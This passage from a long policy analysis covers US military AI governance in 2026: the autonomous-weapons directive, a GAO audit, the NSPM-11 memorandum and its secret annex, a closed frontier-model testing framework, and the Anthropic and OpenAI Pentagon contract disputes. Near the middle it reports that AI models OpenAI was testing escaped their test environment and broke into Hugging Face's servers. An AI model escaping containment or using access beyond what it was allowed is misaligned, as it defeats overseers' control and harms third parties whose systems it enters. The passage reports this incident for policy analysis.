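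The Pentagon has meanwhile kept working on the forces that would use these weapons. It wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to begin operating by October 2027, according to Vincent's December 2 report, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The report describes the command's schedule in detail, based on a memo the department had not released, but mentions no new version of the directive.

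The 2023 version is public because the department cleared it for release, but its text does not require the department to publish a successor. The 2024 law entitles the defense committees to be told of any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may already know whether the Pentagon has changed the directive.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could cause friendly-fire deaths and harm civilians. Gallego (2026) added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an accident, hoping that an allied government would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested answers by June 26. About a week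 after he wrote, NOTUS reported that he had received none.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons and that his team had drafted the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that do not attack their own troops, but a less immediate interest in protecting foreign civilians. Outsiders would need to see the reviews to know how the Pentagon balances the two.

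### What the auditors found in October 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published one of the few independent reviews of how the Pentagon applies its AI rules. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined the department's "Responsible AI" guidance. The guidance began in 2020 with five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memo added six tenets, on subjects such as governance and testing, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks.

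GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, Defense Intelligence Agency, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, or software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision.

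Officials involved in the projects gave the answers between June 12 and August 14, 2025, so they describe the Pentagon before Hegseth told it, in his January 2026 strategy, to become an "AI-first" force. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes GAO's warning that the ten cases cannot show how common a problem is across the department. Officials knew of 378 AI projects in February 2026 and thought the real number was probably higher.

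All ten organizations had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had begun to do so. But four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, though the tenets call for monitoring.

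Six project teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four had not. A team that tests carefully ought to find risks, so the six projects are not necessarily worse than the other four. GAO's Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that some projects were also at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

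Two of the replies in Bot Mutiny concern secrecy. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, so staff lacked them where outside scrutiny is weakest. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of its contractors' proprietary models. Commercial secrecy can therefore add to the technical obstacles in what Deeks calls the double black box.

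The offices responsible for the guidance also had problems. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organizations told GAO that the council could have helped with difficulties they faced during that time. Only three of the ten authorized Responsible AI jobs were filled in February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

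Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with both the ethical principles and the 2022 plan, and officials must verify this in the senior reviews. This gives the tenets more force for these weapons than Czyz's description to NPR suggests: "a memo, right, at the end of the day", and not a formal instruction. Officials are supposed to check weapons against a plan that the department has not finished carrying out, with help from an office that has lost or never hired most of its specialists.

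GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter setting out the council's duties and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. The Pentagon accepted both new recommendations by email but had acted on neither by October 22. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

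In a January speech, Hegseth said openly that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". A public official can defend that judgment, but voters can't decide whether they agree without knowing what the imperfect systems do.

### The inspector general

*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, a redacted November 2024 report by the Pentagon's own inspector general, found some of the same weaknesses before GAO did. The Pentagon's AI office was late in producing both its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. As a result, according to the inspector general, other officials did not know exactly what the office was responsible for and confused its role with that of the chief information officer. The inspector general confirmed that the office had completed one of its two recommendations. The office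 had agreed to the other but not yet finished it.

An inspector general can see more than a journalist can but is less independent than a judge. By law, the defense secretary can stop an audit that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he decides that this is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then report the decision to Congress. The president can also remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's, Robert Storch, along with more than a dozen others. These powers matter most for an audit of weapons approvals, because the files could easily contain operational plans.

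### Maven and software that recommends targets

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 as its flagship AI project. According to GAO, the software detects and identifies objects in images and video for military commands and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time. A commander can use the results to choose what to attack.

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so whether it covers a program can depend on where the program runs, even though its mistakes could kill the same people either way. If a program running at a headquarters marks a building as a likely missile store, and an officer sends an aircraft to bomb it, the program can fall outside the directive. If engineers put the same program into a drone, it becomes part of a weapon, and the directive's testing rules apply even if an operator chooses every target.

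The Pentagon responds that a person makes the decision. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for any AI tool's lawful use. This makes it clear whom to blame but does not ensure that the operator can judge the tool's recommendation. Israeli officers also had formal responsibility for the decision, yet they reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name.

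The 2026 war with Iran made the question more urgent. NOTUS says AI systems helped troops identify likely targets, and that Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It is unclear whether AI helped choose the school. Investigators would need to know which records the software used, what it displayed and what officers checked.

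The public rules for software that recommends targets are the general laws of war, the Pentagon's ethical principles and its Responsible AI guidance. None of them sets a maximum error rate for target recommendations or a minimum time for checking one. More detailed rules may exist. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item, Bloomberg examined internal Pentagon documents in June 2026 and reported that the department had updated its targeting doctrine to give AI a larger role. This second-hand account does not show what the doctrine now requires of an officer.

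It is also hard to find out how many such programs there are. The Pentagon is exempt from filing the inventory of AI uses that other federal agencies submit, as GAO noted in a study of generative AI. In 2022 GAO found that the department's own inventory left out classified activities.

The Senate's defense bill would cover some of this software by forbidding the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to planning. Horowitz, despite his confidence in the military, told NOTUS that a law on the human role in decisions to use force was a good example of what Congress could contribute. But the bill does not explain the phrase either, so an officer could not learn from it how closely she must examine a target before approving a strike.

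## The 2026 White House AI directives and their undisclosed parts

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It sets AI policy for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs a national security system, and a single paragraph orders the update to the Pentagon's weapons directive. Three days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order on testing the most advanced AI models before their developers release them. Both texts are public, but each requires officials to write further rules, and outsiders have seen almost none of these.

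### Biden's memorandum and its public limits

The federal government has separate AI rules for civilian and national security work. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president, writes the civilian rules, which cover matters such as housing, hiring and financial services and exempt national security systems. While the Biden administration was still drafting rules for those systems, Just Security warned that the exemption had unclear limits and might reach from military targeting to immigration enforcement. An agency that does both police and intelligence work could then avoid the civilian rules by calling a program a national security system. The FBI used AI to score tips from the public, but its published privacy assessment of that system did not mention AI.

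President Biden issued the missing rules on October 24, 2024, in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told agencies to adopt AI quickly while protecting human rights, civil liberties and privacy. The AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, would lead voluntary testing of new commercial models, and other agencies would run classified tests in their own fields.

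A public framework accompanied the memorandum. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework prohibited certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or taking humans out of the loop when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also identified "high-impact" uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk.

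NSM-25 also had a classified annex. Biden disclosed only that it dealt with further sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, so readers of the public framework could not be sure they had seen every rule. But the framework's prohibitions were public, so an inspector general or a leaker who found an agency doing something prohibited could have shown the public which rule it had broken.

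### What NSPM-11 changed

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out the new policy under four pillars. Under "adoption", agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Under "adaptation", they should use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build their own where security or the mission requires it. Under "assurance", systems must be tested, reliable and controllable, so that staff can monitor and correct them. Under "accountability", commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and AI must not be used for censorship, for building in ideological bias, or for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance.

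The assurance pillar includes a new requirement that agencies ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military or intelligence agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause follows the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. The military has an obvious interest in software that nobody can switch off during a battle, but the clause also removes a possible check on how agencies use AI. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli defense unit after finding evidence of mass surveillance. A supplier bound by this clause could not do the same to an American agency without the government's approval. It might even need approval to correct a dangerous fault if the correction materially changed the model.

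As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A list of specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
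| High-impact uses | A list, with extra scrutiny | No list |
| Minimum safeguards | Published risk-management practices | A general duty to test, with details to follow |
| Classified annex | Attached, with its subject partly described | Due within 90 days, on "sensitive national security issues" |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 argued that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors. It called civil liberties "non-negotiable". EPIC replied that NSPM-11 gives agencies little idea of how to protect those liberties. It also objected to a passage about the privacy of "American citizens", because the Constitution and privacy laws protect many noncitizens too. Hasbajrami, who challenged the FBI's searches of his messages, was a permanent resident, not a citizen.

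Klare (2026) was more favorable in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, treating the surveillance ban and the testing requirements as signs of new restraint. He compared NSPM-11 with Trump's 2025 policy, whereas EPIC compared it with Biden's framework, so both may be right. The surveillance ban adds little, however, because it covers only surveillance that was already illegal.

Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, is mostly sympathetic to the memorandum in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He thinks it requires agencies to achieve speed and safeguards together, and that its standard for reliable systems is precise. But he points out that it does not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He wants Congress to write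 the main parts of the policy into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. This would take the decision away from officials whose interpretation of "lawful" may be secret.

### The documents that were due in the autumn

NSPM-11 set a deadline of September 3 for the updated weapons directive, the classified annex and a policy on AI in national security systems. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems must write the policy. A related White House directive, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets the committee's structure and the NSA director's role as "National Manager" for these systems. The new policy should match the civilian AI rules as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". That wording would allow the policy to follow the civilian rules almost entirely or hardly at all.

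It is unclear whether officials issued any of these three documents. NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy or announce the annex, so their silence does not prove they missed the deadline.

Two more documents were due on October 3. One is a strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all the agencies. The other is a standard set of methods for testing AI systems. The strategy was evidently meant to be published, because White House officials were to review it "prior to publication". The testing methods were to be published only "where appropriate". Neither document appears to be public. The testing methods matter because NSPM-11 relies on testing for much of the protection that Biden's lists used to provide.

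### What outsiders can infer about the annex

If the annex exists, it almost certainly binds the agencies, as other presidential directives do. Each agency must revise its own policies once officials have issued the new guidance, so staff may end up following manuals shaped by an annex they have never read.

The annex cannot lawfully permit what a statute forbids, and the memorandum requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". But executive branch lawyers interpret that law first. OLC's opinion on the boat strikes shows how much a secret interpretation can differ from what outsiders think the law means.

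Outsiders know very little else about the annex. It could loosen the public limits, add stricter ones or deal with something else. Biden's annex was partly about foreign adversaries, and Trump's may be too. No public evidence suggests that Trump's annex permits abuse.

However, the wording of the surveillance ban leaves room for a secret permission. The ban covers "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, so a president could exempt a lawful activity by authorizing it in a classified annex, without changing the public text. A flat prohibition on a named practice is harder to get around this way, because a secret permission would contradict it and anyone cleared to read both texts could see the contradiction.

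### How the government tests new models

The executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns AI models that could help people break into computers. It requires officials to develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of a model's cyber abilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that decision after consulting other officials.

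Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The company and the government can then choose those partners together so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can strengthen their defenses early. The order states that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license.

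The White House met the August 1 deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official acknowledged the framework was unclassified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

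On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that the order does not require publication. Allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

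### Voluntary testing or licensing

A framework that companies are free to ignore binds no one, so it is not secret law. Critics argue that companies cannot ignore this one in practice, and their best evidence is what happened to Anthropic in June.

On June 12 the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework, states that public access to both models stopped for everyone worldwide within ninety minutes. It adds that the government had never used this export authority to control access to an AI model. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a few trusted partners, and the government did not disclose their names or how it had chosen them. It lifted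 the controls on June 30.

By then OpenAI appeared to have limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two episodes proved the order had created an involuntary licensing system in practice. In August the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only.

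*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, used the same description. It raised questions that publishing the framework could answer, such as which models the framework covers, who can read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

There are reasons to doubt this. The order expressly disclaims licensing. The action against Anthropic rested on export controls, not the framework, and those controls ended after 18 days. No public evidence shows that the government has punished a company for declining to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that major developers might refuse to take part and leave dangerous models untested.

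For the largest companies, though, the critics have the better argument. A company that believes the government can take its best product off the market in an afternoon has a strong reason to seek approval before selling it, even if no law requires a license. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion to ordinary rulemaking. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments and must defend the final rule in court if somebody challenges it.

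### Fair notice

Fair notice is the principle that a government may not penalize people under a rule they had no reasonable chance to know. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's findings against two broadcasters because the agency had not warned them that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity could count as indecent. Similarly, under FOIA, if an agency fails to publish a rule that belongs in the Federal Register, it may not use the rule against anyone who did not actually know of it.

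Suppose a small company that was not invited to the August meetings trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in software. The score threshold for a "covered" model is classified and the framework is unpublished, so the company does not know whether its model is covered or what it would agree to by taking part. It may lose a month while its rivals sell their models if it submits its own, but it risks an order like the one Anthropic received if it releases the model without asking.

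A large developer inside the process is better off. It can read the procedure, submit a model and learn the result, although it may never see the tests. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the company can comply by asking each time, but it can't predict the answer. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) gives correspondingly general advice. It suggests that developers consider preparing for the classified tests and allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules.

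This difference may also distort competition. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Axios, however, reported that the meetings covered open-source models and that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive favors such models, took part. An independent programmer who publishes a model for free still has no obvious way to find out what the government expects. Protect Democracy adds that outsiders cannot tell whether officials choose trusted partners on merit or as a favor.

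The usual security argument for secrecy is strong for the benchmarks. If the NSA published its tests, foreign hackers could learn which abilities it fears most, and perhaps which weaknesses in American networks concern it. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. Publishing the score at which a program flags a suspicious phone would create the same problem.

The argument is much weaker for the framework. A hacker gains little from knowing how a company applies, how long a review lasts, what confidentiality terms it signs or who picks the trusted partners. Some negotiated terms could reveal how a company protects its models, but officials could black those out. Protect Democracy accepts the distinction and does not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In the remark reporters quoted, the official who declined to "broadcast" the framework did not identify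 any harm from publishing it.

Outside researchers had a practical reason to want the text after an accident in July. According to Protect Democracy, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the failure, and the independent groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Researchers working on remedies still could not find out whether the government's review would detect such behavior, or whether their remedies conflicted with its requirements.

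The public order is somewhat concerning because it mentions only tests of cyber "capabilities". Such a test can measure whether a model is able to break into a server, but it may not show whether the model would do so without being asked.

### Ways to obtain the hidden documents

Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7, asking for the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority. It also asked for fast processing, which each agency had ten days to grant or deny. A sworn statement records an email from the Office of the National Cyber Director on the tenth day (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group considered the agencies' responses inadequate and sued on September 1. It asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an early order to speed up the release, because new models were passing through the review every few weeks.

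The suit has one advantage over EPIC's attempt to get the surveillance court's opinion on search filters, because the government cannot rely on FOIA's exemption for classified material if the framework is unclassified, as the White House acknowledges it is. The government could still try to withhold parts as companies' trade secrets or as internal deliberations. The deliberations claim would be hard to sustain for a finished framework that officials are applying to companies, especially after Judge Engelmayer rejected a similar claim about the boat strike opinion. A judge would still be unlikely to order the release of NSPM-11's annex, because it is classified.

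Members of Congress can ask for more than the public can, but neither directive obliges the White House to give them the unpublished parts. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that some lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach to AI.

Lawmakers also have some leverage. The June order created a clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, where companies and agencies exchange information about software flaws. The White House announced it in a July 14 press release that did not name the participating companies or give the terms. The exchange depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share such information, and a senior official said that without its renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The protections were due to lapse on September 30. In August the Senate voted to extend them to December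 11, while the House passed a bill without an extension. They could have demanded GOLD EAGLE's terms in return for their votes, much as Wyden tried to use the expiry of Section 702.

A statute would be a more lasting solution than a bargain over one deadline. The Congressional Research Service lists two proposals on AI testing: the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which covers transparency and security testing. As the service describes them, neither would make a president disclose directives or their annexes. Congress already has a model for such a rule, since the Pentagon must tell the defense committees within 30 days when it changes its autonomous weapons directive. A similar duty for NSPM-11 would at least let the committees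 establish whether the annex exists. If it does, cleared members could compare it with the public ban on unauthorized surveillance.

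## The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies

NSPM-11 leaves open who decides what counts as a lawful use of a commercial AI model. The Pentagon and its suppliers have been settling much of that question in contracts the public cannot read in full. OpenAI has posted a few clauses from its agreement, and the government has released several hundred heavily redacted pages of other contract documents.

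Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, unlike a statute, which Congress debates in public and which applies to everyone. Many of the AI deals also appear to be "other transaction" agreements, Tillipman writes. These fall outside the standard federal purchasing rules, so the parties negotiate even the procedure for resolving disputes. An unpublished limit on how the military may use a model comes close to secret law by Manes's test.

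### How the dispute began

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. For this work Anthropic loosened its usual policy to allow uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

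That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, requiring each to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. He also directed the department to choose models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Congress did not vote on these requirements. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, later proposed a similar clause.

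Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On February 24 Hegseth gave him three days to agree and said he would otherwise label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

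Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours later. On May 1 the department announced contracts with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and the startup Reflection AI (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026).

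Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been closer to agreement than their public statements suggested. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a blog post sympathetic to Anthropic and based partly on private sources, thezvi reported that they had probably found acceptable wording on weapons. The Pentagon still insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

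### The litigation

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each in a different court. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the designation under one statute and against the wider ban on Anthropic's products. She found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticizing them. The government had first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it had no way to do this, the government argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. The government also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

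On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other statute, by two votes to one. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". Under that wording, a supplier can become a security risk by acting on its own interpretation of a contract, even if no court has decided whose interpretation is correct.

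Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Neither case required a court to define "all lawful purposes".

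### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published is narrower, because it defines most of these limits by reference to laws and policies outside the contract.

| Clause | Outside source | Who interprets it first | Can the Pentagon change the source? |
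|---|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | All applicable law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols | Pentagon lawyers and OLC | Not the statutes, but it can change its own requirements and protocols |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where a rule requires human control | Law, regulation and Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Yes, if the rule is its own policy |
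| No other high-stakes decisions where a rule requires human approval | The same | The Pentagon | Yes, if the rule is its own policy |
| Testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems | Directive 3000.09 of January 25, 2023 | The Pentagon | Yes, but the contract cites the 2023 version |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | The Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives | Executive branch lawyers, and the surveillance court on some questions | Only the directives; the president can change the order |
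| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | The Posse Comitatus Act and other law | Pentagon lawyers and OLC | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance (added March 2) | The Fourth Amendment and two statutes | Executive branch lawyers, and the surveillance court on some questions | No, but it can interpret "surveillance" |

The weapons clause may forbid very little. It applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it applies only where another rule already requires a person's approval.

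OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. It runs the software in the cloud, not on a drone or missile, and says this rules out fully autonomous weapons. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model in a distant data center could steer a drone, much as a human pilot does now. That is right in principle, although such a weapon would depend on a communications link that an enemy could jam.

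The intelligence clause names weightier sources, but "unconstrained" is a weak word because a lawyer could argue almost any internal procedure constrains the monitoring. One of the sources, Executive Order 12333, sets the president's general rules for intelligence work. According to the OLC opinion that Senator Whitehouse read out in 2007, a president can depart from an executive order without telling anyone.

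The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military to enforce civilian law, with exceptions that Congress has made. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon permits whatever the act and other laws permit, so it adds no protection beyond them. However, OpenAI could claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon broke those laws.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. This could be the most useful limit because it depends less on how "surveillance" is defined, but OpenAI described the clause without publishing it. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he was not confident in the language and did not believe parts of it. He noted that excluding the intelligence agencies would seem to keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent work on the war with Iran.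 Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

### What "as they exist today" could freeze

OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not gain new permissions by changing them later. The published text clearly supports this only for the testing clause, which cites the 2023 directive by date. If the Pentagon has replaced that directive, as Trump ordered it to, OpenAI can argue that the 2023 testing standards still apply. It cannot use the date to preserve a requirement that a person approve each attack, because the 2023 directive never contained one.

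No other published clause ties a law or policy to a date. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company meant the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten calls this a highly unusual way to interpret a contract, and the national security law expert it consulted doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Astral Codex Ten also points out that the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" is undated and that later clauses may not override it.

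If OpenAI is right, the freeze could preserve the wording of the statutes, the executive order and the directives as of early 2026, but not necessarily how officials interpret them. Government lawyers stretched the word "relevant" in Section 215 to cover nearly everyone's phone records, though the word itself stayed the same. A freeze might even protect a bad interpretation if the government had already secretly adopted it when OpenAI signed.

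### When the controlling interpretation is classified

Suppose a company had licensed its software to the NSA in 2007 for "all lawful purposes", and the agency had used it to trace contacts through the phone records archive. The agency would have complied with the contract, because the surveillance court had approved the program. A clause requiring compliance with the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes would not have prevented this use, because the court believed the program complied with both. The company's lawyers would have first seen the court's interpretation of the law in 2013, two years before the Second Circuit rejected it.

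OpenAI's lawyers can read the statutes named in the contract, but not the secret interpretation of Section 702 that Senator Wyden has warned about. Giving some of the company's engineers security clearances does not solve this, because a clearance alone does not entitle anyone, even an agency's own lawyers, to see a particular legal opinion. If the Pentagon tells a supplier that a use is lawful, the supplier may have no legal text to check that claim against.

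### An example: purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone location records that a data broker collected through weather and game apps. The records list device numbers instead of names, but a phone probably spends most nights at its owner's home. An analyst asks OpenAI's model which phones were at a mosque in Tulsa last Friday and then traveled to New York.

The office would first ask whether the search is lawful without the contract. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The government distinguishes between demanding records and buying them. In a 2021 memo to Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, wrote that it did not think the decision required a warrant for commercially available data. Under that interpretation, the search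 counts as a lawful purpose.

The February 28 clauses might not stop it either. A government lawyer could argue that information for sale is not "private", or that a question about one mosque on one day is not "unconstrained".

The March 2 addition is much stronger. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and says the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through commercially acquired personal information. An ordinary reader would conclude that it forbids the Tulsa search.

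Carson, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, imagined how an "evil" Pentagon general counsel might get around the contract's limits. The lawyer could argue that analyzing a purchased file is not "surveillance", because the contract cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which gives that word a technical meaning centered on intercepting communications. The lawyer could also argue that a single search that names no target is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring", because those words suggest watching someone over time.

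Carson did not predict that the Pentagon would argue this, and thought the new language went beyond current law if officials applied it in good faith. If a case reached court, a judge would also be reluctant to adopt the hostile interpretation, because the parties expressly mentioned commercially acquired information and that interpretation would give those words almost no effect.

Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" offers another way around the clause. An analyst might ask an AI system about a foreign smuggler's associates and receive a page about an American, which the Pentagon could call an incidental result. The dispute over search filters raised a similar problem, but in that case a court could at least compare the software with the statute.

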